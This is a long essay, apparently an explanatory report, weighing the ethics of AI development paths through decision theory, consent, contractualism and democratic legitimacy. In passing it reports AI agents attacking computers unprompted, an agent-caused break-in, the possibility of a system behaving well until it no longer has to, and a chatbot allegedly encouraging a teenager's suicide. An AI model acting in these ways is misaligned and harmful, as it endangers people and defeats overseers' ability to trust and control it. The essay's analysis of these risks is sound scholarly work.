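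Minimax regret means choosing the path with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a path falls short of the best one in the same circumstances. Pacing falls 20 points short of racing if the risk is low, and 15 points short of prohibition if the risk is high. Its largest regret is therefore 20, compared with 45 for racing and 60 for prohibition, so someone following this rule would choose pacing. The economist Charles Manski has defended the rule for public policy when evidence cannot establish the probabilities, and it suits a government that wants to avoid a large error in either direction.

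However, an option that the rule rejects can still change its choice among the others. Suppose a fourth path is proposed, an emergency programme of defences worth 10 if the risk is low and 100 if it is high. Its largest regret is 90, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But because it does so well under high risk, the largest regret of pacing rises to 70, while that of prohibition stays at 60. Under the rule, the government should now switch from pacing to prohibition. Critics think a sensible rule should not work like this, and it gives lobbyists a reason to add proposals they do not want adopted.

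A compromise is to use a range of probabilities, which draws on whatever the experts do know. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for this: calculate the expected value of each path at every probability considered credible, then choose the path with the highest minimum. If the credible range runs from 10% to 60%, the minimum is 40 for racing, 50 for pacing and 40.5 for prohibition, so pacing wins. But if the range extends to 90%, the minimum for pacing falls to 35 and prohibition wins, so a few very worried experts can determine the choice if the government counts them as credible.

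### Precaution on both sides

Governments often express this caution as a precautionary principle. Its strong form forbids anything that might do serious harm until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this form is paralysing, because regulation might do serious harm too, so the principle forbids both acting and refusing to act.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower version. When the worst case is catastrophic, regulators may take special measures against it even if they cannot reliably estimate its probability, but they must still consider the costs and dangers of those measures. So a small chance of losing control of AI could justify expensive safeguards, though not automatically every safeguard.

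Opponents of delay can also appeal to the principle, because slowing AI may let people die of diseases that AI would have cured, give an authoritarian state the lead, or leave humanity without AI's help against a plague. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar point about precaution in general in 2002, arguing that for almost any speculative catastrophe an action might cause, someone can imagine another that the action might prevent.

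One reply is that extinction is permanent, while survivors can still cure a disease later. This answers the medical objection only for people who think extinction is bad beyond the deaths it involves. It does not answer the objection about plagues, because a plague might also end humanity. On plagues, supporters of precaution can point out that other protections exist, such as vaccines and clean air, and that a few years' delay adds only a few years of exposure.

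Decision-makers can also ask how well researchers understand each danger. Developers have already seen AI agents attack computers without being instructed to, so loss of control is more than an imagined possibility. Fear of engineered plagues is also justified by this test, because biologists understand how viruses spread. Precaution therefore gives some support to a short delay with a clear purpose, but much less to a permanent ban that also blocks a possible defence.

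### Paying to find out

A government can also choose the path that lets it change course later. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, using the example of a wilderness that a developer can build on later but nobody can restore once it is gone.

If the risk is equally likely to be high or low, the options in the table are worth an average of 50 points for racing and 42.5 for prohibition. If the government could instead wait a year, losing 10 points but learning whether the risk is high, it would race if the risk was low and get 90, or prohibit if the risk was high and get 35. Waiting is therefore worth 62.5 on average, which is better than deciding now.

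If the government waits and learns nothing, it loses 10 points and the value drops to 40. With a chance x of learning the truth, waiting is worth 40 + 22.5x, so it beats racing only if x is above about 44%. The argument for waiting therefore depends on research being likely to reveal the truth, and an irreversible danger does not by itself justify delay.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may be harmful. If a disaster reveals that it is, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

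Society learns from the years that pass without a disaster. Suppose people start with a 50% belief that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology has a 20% chance each year of causing a disaster, while a harmless one never causes one. The chance that a harmful technology causes no disaster in five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After five years without a disaster, the belief that the technology is harmful should therefore fall to 0.33/(0.33 + 1), or about 25%.

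Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows, with sectors where a disaster would do less damage adopting earlier. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because faster growth makes a later disaster bigger compared with what society gives up by waiting now. Companies that do not pay for all the damage adopt too quickly. A single tax or rule for every sector helps but generally does not fix the problem, because the sectors differ.

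The result contradicts the intuition that a very promising technology should be adopted quickly. But the model assumes that the technology is stable and that society survives a disaster. Five years without serious incidents from today's AI would be little evidence of how a much stronger system would behave in the sixth, particularly if that system can behave well until it no longer has to. The model also concerns adoption, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened before any sector had adopted the agents. The model supports restricting AI in hospitals or power grids before restricting it in marketing better than it supports any particular limit on the pace of training.

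### Doubt about values

Even if everyone agreed about the facts, some people would still be unsure what to value, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. For example, a legislator may not know whether to count only people now alive or everyone who might ever live.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that someone unsure which moral theory is right should pick the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a theory. To calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies each theory's score for it by one's confidence in that theory and adds up the results. For example, a legislator who is 60% confident that only present people count would multiply that theory's score for each option by 0.6.

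| Path | Only present people count (60%) | Future people count fully (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Pacing | 90 | 60 | 78 |
| Prohibition | 20 | 100 | 52 |

The legislator should choose pacing, although neither theory ranks it first. A legislator who followed only the more probable theory would race and ignore a 40% chance that racing is a grave mistake.

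The two columns have no common unit. The scores of a theory that counts trillions of future people might reasonably be much larger. If they are more than about 2.6 times as large, prohibition wins, and if they are less than a quarter as large, racing wins. Nothing in either theory determines how to convert its scores into the other's. MacAskill and his co-authors propose rescaling theories so that their scores are equally spread out. This stops one theory from winning just because its numbers are big, but it also ignores the possibility that much more is at stake if that theory is true.

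Bostrom suggested avoiding the common unit by imagining a moral parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide the result, so that a majority can't ignore the rest.

With 60 delegates for present people and 40 for future people, there would be a 60% chance of racing and a 40% chance of prohibition if they failed to agree. The first group scores that gamble at 68 and the second at 40. They score pacing at 90 and 60, so both accept it, and nobody has to compare one theory's points with the other's. The outcome still depends on the bargaining rules and on which paths are available. If the only choices were racing and prohibition, the delegates would have nothing to trade.

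Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach. They think what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, and that sincere doubt does not excuse acting on a false one. That may be correct about blame, but it does not help the legislator decide how to vote.

### Fixing the triggers in advance

People who disagree about probabilities can sometimes agree on a rule that sets in advance what evidence will change the course. For example, companies could agree to stop training stronger models if progress doubles again within a year, and to resume only after auditors have approved their safeguards. Naam should expect this rule to change almost nothing, while thezvi should expect it to take effect soon, so both have a reason to accept it. The rule also makes it harder for either side to explain the evidence away afterwards.

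Such a rule works best if it binds people's actions, regardless of what they still believe. The participants in *Roots of Disagreement* looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Waiting for evidence to produce agreement could therefore take far too long.

Anthropic's experience shows how a trigger can fail. One of its safety thresholds is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. In August 2026 it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called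 it plausible that the overall speedup had passed a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the later evidence shows that Anthropic has now crossed it.

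Even perfect access to the data might not settle this. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, then on the simplest reading AI alone has raised the speed from 1 to 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2, although the total speed has reached it. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes 2, so the company's position relative to the threshold cannot be determined from the scores. With this much uncertainty, a company that measures its own progress and has a stock market listing ahead has a strong incentive to favour a low estimate.

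A better rule would specify an independent judge, the measure, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. It could require companies to stop as soon as the top of the interval passes 2, which has already happened, or only once the bottom does, which has not. Under the first version, companies will sometimes stop unnecessarily, and under the second they may continue for months after they should have stopped. Legislators have to decide which mistake is worse, and maximin and expected value can lead to different answers.

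## Who gains, who bears the risk, and what they are owed

Stopping AI training too early hurts different people than stopping too late. If a company stops too early, patients wait longer for treatments that its next model might have helped find. If it stops too late, people may lose their jobs or their lives, including people who have never used its products. Expected-value calculations ignore this difference. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, observes that they make no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for your own benefit and exposing someone else to that risk for your own benefit.

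### The people each path affects

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the entries below on cures, poverty and catastrophe are conjecture. Most of the evidence is about how today's AI affects workers, users and people who live near data centres.

| Group | Racing | Pacing or pausing | Prohibiting superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Earliest chance of a cure | Some die waiting | Cures come only from weaker AI and ordinary research |
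| Workers in exposed jobs | Little time to retrain | More time to retrain | Weaker AI may still replace them |
| Poorer countries | Early benefits, if richer countries share them | Time to negotiate a share | No country dominates through superintelligence, but none gets its help |
| Users | New products sooner, with less testing | Later products, with more testing | Weaker products stay legal |
| Communities near data centres | Rapid building, with more tax revenue and more pollution | Slower building | Probably fewer giant sites |
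| Developers and shareholders | The largest profits, for whoever wins | Delayed revenue | Loss of much of what investors hoped for |
| Children | The most years at risk, and the most to gain | More time for safety work | Protection from this risk, but no superintelligent medicine |
| AI systems, if any are conscious | Mass creation before anyone understands their needs | Time to study them | The most capable never exist |

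Some people have more reason than others to want AI launched early. Bostrom points out that a healthy young person can wait for a safer launch, while an old or very ill person may not live to see it. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. He infers that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarianism recommends, should launch earlier than one that weighs everyone equally.

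Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to answer the objection that people of that age have a weaker claim to more life because they have already had a full one. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they still valued their time. Many old people also care about their grandchildren, who have more years to lose in a catastrophe. But young people care about their parents too, and Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

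His argument about the poor is shakier, because it assumes that the new medicine reaches them, and his paper doesn't cover how the benefits would be divided between countries. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, predicts that the United States and China will keep most of the gains and stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers did with non-proliferation treaties. That is a guess, but medicine has a worrying precedent. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV a manageable disease for patients in rich countries, while most African patients had to wait for the drugs until well into the 2000s.

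People who live near data centres can already see some of the harms. Residents of Memphis objected to pollution from the gas turbines that xAI, Musk's AI company, used to power a data centre there. In Loudoun County, Virginia, though, data centres pay a large share of local taxes. Unlike most of the other groups, neighbours often get a say beforehand, in planning hearings.

Users get cheap help with work, study and health, but some have come to harm. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

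Developers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they stand to gain far more than most people if things go well, so they could rationally accept a risk that most people would refuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a ban, lists losses to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks, along with the loss of beneficial AI. Losing the beneficial AI is morally worse, because shareholders chose to risk their money, while the people with cancer whom that AI might have helped did not choose to be ill.

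### What is happening to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in 2025 by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where AI does tasks in place of people, and were much less visible where it helps people do them.

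Critics argue that technology companies would have hired fewer young programmers anyway, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and the companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The economists had anticipated this objection. They compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and repeated the analysis without technology companies. The gap remained. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a firm that cuts costs for other reasons may still cut beginners in exposed jobs first.

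By contrast, a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. The two results can be reconciled, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing employees. Average earnings and hours among existing workers can therefore stay flat while graduates struggle to find a first job.

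Both studies cover AI that was much less able to work alone than the agents of late 2026, so neither is a good guide to what comes next. There is even less evidence for poorer countries. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones, but these figures measure exposure, and an exposed worker may become more productive or lose her job.

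If the American finding is right, a small group bears the losses from a change that benefits employers and customers. Compensation would address much of their complaint, and a tax on the gains could pay for it. People who die in a catastrophe cannot be compensated, so the ethics of risk concentrates on what developers are permitted to do beforehand.

### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Children have the most years at stake and cannot consent to the risk themselves. Parents may accept a dangerous operation for a child, but only for the child's own good, and AI developers do not have a parent's role. Future people cannot consent either, and philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who are never born.

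AI systems might also have interests. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) notes that philosophers widely regard consciousness as enough to give a being moral status, so an AI that could suffer could be wronged. Whether any machine is or could be conscious is deeply contested. According to Inshe.tv, Amodei has said that Anthropic does not know whether its models are conscious but allows that they might be.

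The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that when nobody can tell whether a system is conscious, the cautious choice is to treat it as if it might be. This is more pressing because a company can run a very large number of copies of one model, and a mistake about one would be a mistake about all of them. But such caution would put people at risk if developers hesitated to switch off a dangerous system for fear of wronging it, when it may feel nothing. A slower path avoids some of this conflict, since researchers could look for signs of consciousness before companies depended on the systems.

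### Asking for consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, the head of an AI company has asked hardly any of the people whose lives he may be risking.

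Doctors may not expose a patient to a serious risk without the patient's consent. Extending this rule to everyone a decision might affect would give each of them a veto. If one person in a million refused to accept superintelligence, about 8,200 people would have blocked it. The same rule would forbid power stations, airports and new roads, because each endangers somebody who objects. Häggström accepts this difficulty. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything weaker than a veto should no longer be called informed consent.

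Consent can take weaker forms. Chung and Schiff, who test AI governance against social contract theories, distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. People consent tacitly by going along with something. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but using one to write a letter hardly signals agreement to a risk of extinction, and people who refuse to use AI face the same risk. In 1748 David Hume mocked a similar argument about governments, comparing it to the claim that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

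Some opponents of superintelligence argue that developing it without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes this argument to Yudkowsky and Soares and to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) urges governments to block autonomous AI that is smarter than people and to keep AI as a tool. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly accuses AI companies of praising democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

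The argument is strongest if "humanity" means a collective body whose consent need not be unanimous, which is Häggström's own solution. He asks for democratic consent, given in elections where AI is a central issue and voters are well informed. He adds that companies would need this consent even if there were no risk of extinction, because even a successful superintelligence would upend every part of the labour market. However, a majority can still outvote people who would rather not take the risk, and voters in one country cannot consent for people in another.

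Even those who would say yes disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's limit the Faust parameter, and he puts his own at a 2% chance of extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them, so anyone asked for consent needs to know the risk of the whole path.

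### A fair share of the benefits

In his own 2003 proposal, Hansson tries to keep what is right about consent without giving everyone a veto. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, a motorist endangers pedestrians, but most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and depend on goods delivered by lorry, so others bear similar risks for their benefit.

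Suppose that launching a superintelligence carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, that the alternative is never to launch it, and that a successful launch leads to new medicine that lets people live much longer. Under Hansson's condition, the launch is wrong if some people would bear the risk and get nothing. If a woman has 50 years left and a successful launch would not lengthen her life, the 5% risk shortens it by 2.5 years on average. A successful launch would have to add at least 2.6 years to her life to make up for the risk. A company could therefore make a launch more defensible by guaranteeing her access to the new medicine, even if this did not reduce the risk.

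It is less clear who judges whether something is to her advantage. She might care more about her family's way of life than about living longer, and expect superintelligence to destroy that way of life. If she judges by her own values, anyone with unusual values can block the launch, which brings back the veto. If officials judge by a standard list of benefits, they can expose her to a risk of death for something she does not want. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have hardly got beyond philosophical sketches, and this problem is part of the reason.

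### Justifying the risk to each person

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* summarises contractualism as the view that morality concerns what people can justify to those their actions affect. The test is what a person could reasonably reject, rather than whether they actually consent. In the standard version, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people's complaints are compared one at a time without being added up, so a great many mild headaches never outweigh one death.

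When the effects are uncertain, contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint. Ex ante contractualists base each person's complaint on their prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, while ex post contractualists base it on what actually happens to that person. Suppose a new road saves each of ten million people an hour a month but will kill one of them. Ex ante, every resident gets a useful road in exchange for a tiny risk, so nobody has much to complain about. Ex post, one person loses her life so that others can save some time, and her complaint is by far the largest. The ex post view seems to take the victim more seriously, but it would forbid many ordinary activities.

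The figures below apply both forms to a launch with a 5% risk. The remaining years of life are invented.

| Person | Years left without a launch | Years left if it succeeds | Average with a 5% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2 | 40 | 38 | +36 |
| Healthy person with access to the new medicine | 60 | 100 | 95 | +35 |
| Healthy person without access | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | −2.5 |

Suppose we judge the launch by what each person can expect to lose before the outcome is known. The person without access has the strongest complaint against launching, because she would lose 2.5 years on average, but this is weaker than the strongest complaint against refusing, which is that the patient would lose 36 years. The launch is therefore permissible, even though the person without access bears the risk and gets no benefit. Hansson would forbid the launch until she got access.

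Ex post, the result depends on whether a complaint counts for less when it is less likely to arise. If it doesn't, a healthy person would at worst lose 60 years of life from launching and miss 40 extra years from refusing. Launching is then wrong, even though it will probably harm nobody. This conclusion can change if a successful launch brings lives of 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes. Missing more than a thousand extra years would be the larger loss, unless losing an ordinary lifespan is worse than never receiving an extraordinary one, as many people would say it is.

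If complaints do shrink with their probability, the 60 years count for only 3 and the 40 missed years count for 38, so the launch is permissible again. A launch has a 95% chance of having no victims, because a catastrophe would strike everyone together. The road is certain to kill somebody, so its victim's complaint keeps its full strength. Making complaints depend on probability therefore makes the ex post and ex ante forms agree about extinction, but not about roads.

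Suppose that waiting three years to launch would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The patient would die before the launch and lose about 36 years on average, while a healthy person with access would gain about 4 years from the wait. Because ex ante contractualism compares individual complaints instead of adding them up, it favours launching immediately, however many billions of people the wait would make safer. Most people would find that hard to accept. Some contractualists respond by letting numbers count when the individual stakes are close enough, but 36 years and 4 years may not be.

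### Deaths from waiting

People who oppose a launch without universal consent must also account for the deaths that would follow if nobody launched. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that most people who have ever lived are already dead. The patients who would die under a ban have not agreed to it either, so if a path requires everyone's consent, no path is permissible.

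This is a good reply to anyone who treats consent as the only test, but it leaves open whether the two kinds of death are morally equivalent. The person with heart disease in Bostrom's comparison decides whether to have the operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everybody, including healthy people who have refused it.

Many philosophers also think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is on the way to save five people and can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. Most people think the driver must stop, even though the five will die. If that is right, developers whose AI kills people do something worse than developers who decline to build it and leave people to die of disease.

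The distinction is a better defense for a company that pauses voluntarily than for a government that imposes a ban. The company only fails to help, while the government stops others from helping, and someone who holds back a lifeguard does more than allow a swimmer to drown. Supporters of a ban can reply that the lifeguard's boat might kill everyone on the beach. Societies already accept something similar in medicine, where regulators keep a promising drug off the market until trials are complete, even though some patients die in the meantime.

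How much the distinction matters depends on how much worse killing is than letting die. A 5% risk of killing 8.2 billion people means 410 million deaths on average. Even if a successful launch ended all deaths at once, a ban that did not reduce the risk would have to last almost seven years to allow as many deaths. If killing is three times as bad as letting die, the figure rises to about 21 years. So the distinction justifies a considerable delay, but on these assumptions killing would have to be enormously worse than letting die to justify a permanent ban. Defenders of a permanent ban generally think the risk is far above 5%, and their case depends more on that premise than on the distinction.

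### A refusal to weigh

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, takes a different approach to superintelligence. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* explains that Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to prevent it from dominating humanity and to free it from monopolies so that people can debate it. He insists that the Church does not oppose technological progress. In a column that Inshe.tv summarises, Sanders quotes the encyclical as saying that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed.

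The word "never" separates this view from all the others. Someone who maximises expected value would accept the replacement of humanity if its successors were happy enough, and a consent theorist would accept it if everyone agreed. On the Pope's view, as Sanders presents it, replacing humanity would be wrong however happy its successors were, and even if everyone agreed.

Some people do oppose this position. Sanders cites a 2017 essay in which Altman predicted that people would be the first species to design its own descendants, and wrote that merging with machines was probably the best outcome. He also cites Musk, who has compared humanity to a program that starts up a larger one. The Catholic Herald (2026) reports that at the launch of the encyclical, Cardinal Fernández criticised forms of posthumanism that propose replacing humanity.

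A person can agree with Leo about replacement without being religious. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could exchange it for something more valuable. Parents do not want to swap their child for a cleverer one, and a person may feel the same way about humanity. A critic can reply that this is only a preference for one's own kind, but that preference seems less objectionable when the alternative is that humanity disappears.

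A ban on surpassing people is harder to defend than a ban on replacing them. Machines have long surpassed people at arithmetic without harming them, and a medical AI that surpasses every doctor could save many lives. The principle works better as a rule that people remain in charge, which rules out any path that aims to hand the world to machines. Pacing, pausing and prohibition can all satisfy this rule, and so can racing if the developers intend to keep control. Choosing between these paths requires a view on how much risk of accidentally losing control is acceptable, so the principle's defenders have to weigh risks like everyone else.

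## What gives anyone the right to decide

Even if people must stay in charge, there is still the question of which people. Someone who knew the best path might still have no right to choose it for everybody else. If a six-week delay were best for every frontier developer, Anthropic would have the right to delay its own model, but not to disable Google's data centres to force a delay there. Conversely, a parliament can have the right to pass a law that turns out to be foolish.

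Legitimacy gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others. People who lose a fair vote, for example, usually have a reason to go along with the result even if they think it is a mistake. Legitimacy matters a great deal for AI because informed people disagree so widely about the risks that any path will look like a mistake to many of them. A person or institution might claim the right to decide because it owns the technology, understands it best, was authorised by voters, or will have to live with the results.

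### Owning the technology

AI companies pay for the chips and the researchers, and they own the resulting models. In a tradition that goes back to John Locke, people may use what they make with their own labour and property without asking permission. Nobody held a vote before the first personal computer went on sale. If inventors needed permission first, there would be fewer inventions, and whoever granted it would have a great deal of power.

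Owning something does not include a right to endanger other people with it. Robert Nozick, one of the strongest defenders of property rights, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that owning a knife does not entitle you to leave it in someone's chest. He also thought people could forbid some risky activities, though they might owe compensation to those the ban disadvantaged. So a developer's ownership helps determine who may sell or delete a model, but not whether the developer may expose 8.2 billion people to a risk of death.

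A defender of private ownership can reply that it protects people from the state. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the former White House adviser describes a 2024 contract that let the US military use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government later found these limits too onerous. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the Department of War dropped the company and declared Claude a supply chain risk. If the government had owned Claude, nobody outside the government could have refused to allow these uses.

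This is a good reason to keep AI out of the hands of a single government, but it supports a right to withhold a technology. That is much easier to defend than a right to launch one, because a company's refusal to supply a weapon leaves most people as they were, while launching a superintelligence changes everyone's prospects.

### Knowing more about it

Plato compared the state to a ship and asked why the sailors should argue over the steering when there was a trained navigator on board. Few voters can follow a paper on interpretability, and a bad decision about AI could kill people who had no part in making it. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent government, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury.

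Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), explains when superior knowledge might create authority. Roughly, you should obey an authority if you are more likely to do what you already have reason to do by obeying it than by relying on your own judgment. Someone wiring a house should follow the electrical code even if she doesn't understand the physics, because houses wired that way rarely burn down. Nobody has a comparable record with superintelligence. Raz's account therefore supports deferring to AI developers about how to protect model weights, but gives them much less authority over whether to build a superintelligence.

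David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule, even if they are always correct. A dietitian may know what you should eat, but that does not entitle her to control your diet. Supporters of expert rule can answer that your diet harms only you, while a bad AI policy harms others. Estlund replies that power over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. A government that wanted to defer to experts on AI, for example, would first have to choose between Geoffrey Hinton, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, and Arvind Narayanan, who wants to build resilience.

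Letting experts appoint themselves is also risky. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that AI executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as reluctant but indispensable guardians, a role that, conveniently for them, requires huge investment and little regulation. This is a reason not to give them the final say, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Hinton and Bengio also warn of catastrophe, and the ban they support would take power from the companies.

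Some democrats go further than Estlund and argue that the public may judge better than the experts. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers. If three people each have a probability p of being right, and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each of three voters is right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%, which is better than a single expert who is right 90% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. The voters must also judge independently, which is doubtful if most of them learn about AI from the companies that sell it. And 101 independent experts would do better still, so Condorcet's jury theorem is a reason to ask many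 people, but not a reason to prefer the public to experts.

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), Hélène Landemore argues that groups whose members think differently can outperform groups of cleverer people who think alike, because like-minded people miss the same things. A nurse or a shop steward may foresee consequences of AI that no engineer would notice. Engineers can estimate the chance that launching an AI system kills everyone, but they also have no special knowledge of how large a chance is worth taking for longer lives.

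### Authorisation by voters

Most democratic theorists base the right to decide on equality. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people who share a society will disagree about how to run it, and that settling those disagreements by equal votes publicly treats everyone as an equal.

Most public debate about AI concerns guardrails. In *AGI and Democracy*, published by Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal argue that democratic publics should first decide whether they want human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), at all. They think governments have skipped this question. A board of directors cannot make that choice for the public, because it does not represent the people whose lives AGI would change.

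Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites suggestions still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, brought together about 1,000 Americans to revise the written principles that guide Claude. The participants could suggest how Claude should behave, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build stronger models. Lazar and Pascal expect investors' interests to prevail in such decisions, and recommend public oversight and a well-funded public developer to work alongside the companies.

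An opponent can answer that voters have already had their say, since elected legislatures could have stopped AI development and chose not to, and Americans elected a president who refuses to slow it down. Lazar and Pascal might reply that people voted for Trump for many reasons and that few of them were thinking about superintelligence. But most laws are passed by politicians whom people elected for other reasons, and those laws still bind people. If Congress openly debated the Sanders and Casar bills and rejected them, it would be hard to deny that Americans had authorised their companies to continue, even if the decision was unwise. The case for saying so would be much weaker if Congress left the bills in committee.

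### Four meanings of democratising AI

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, show that this can mean four things:

- Democratising use means letting more people use AI. Microsoft, for example, set out to put it into every application.
- Democratising development means letting more people help to build it. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
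- Democratising profits means sharing the money more widely. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1%.
- Democratising governance means giving more people influence over how AI is used, developed and shared.

Only influence over governance gives people a say in the direction of AI. Someone could use a chatbot every day, help improve it and get a cheque from its maker, yet have no say in whether that company builds a superintelligence.

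Wider access can conflict with what the public wants. Few people need an AI tool that discovers drugs, but almost anyone could misuse it to find new poisons, so voters might sensibly restrict it. When Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, he said a "centralised, unelected entity" should not control the world's most powerful technology. His solution was to let people download the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion. But a company that releases a model this way is also deciding for everyone, and it cannot take the copies back. When Google researchers withheld the code for an image technique because people might use it to mislead viewers, one person reproduced the technique in 11 days and later released a version that ran on Stable Diffusion.

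Seger and colleagues conclude that access to AI and a share of its profits are good only to the extent that the people affected want them. That seems too strong, because sharing profits with people who cannot afford medicine would be good even if no one had voted for it. But they are right that giving people something does not entitle the donor to decide for them.

They also describe legitimacy as acceptance, meaning that people agree the process was fair and well considered. Acceptance is useful evidence, and surveys can measure it. But propaganda can make people accept a decision-maker with no right to rule, so acceptance alone does not establish that right.

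### Foreigners and future people

Seger and colleagues point out that existing democratic institutions work only for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. An American election treats Americans as equals, but it gives no vote to a Nigerian who would die in the same AI catastrophe. Congress has authority over American companies because Americans elect it and live under its laws, but that doesn't explain why it may let those companies put Nigerians at risk.

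The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin examines it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), starting with the problem of how to decide who can vote. If people vote on this, somebody must first decide who can take part in that earlier vote, and so on without end. Countries avoid the problem by using borders inherited through historical accident, which Goodin thinks are at best a rough guide to whose interests are linked.

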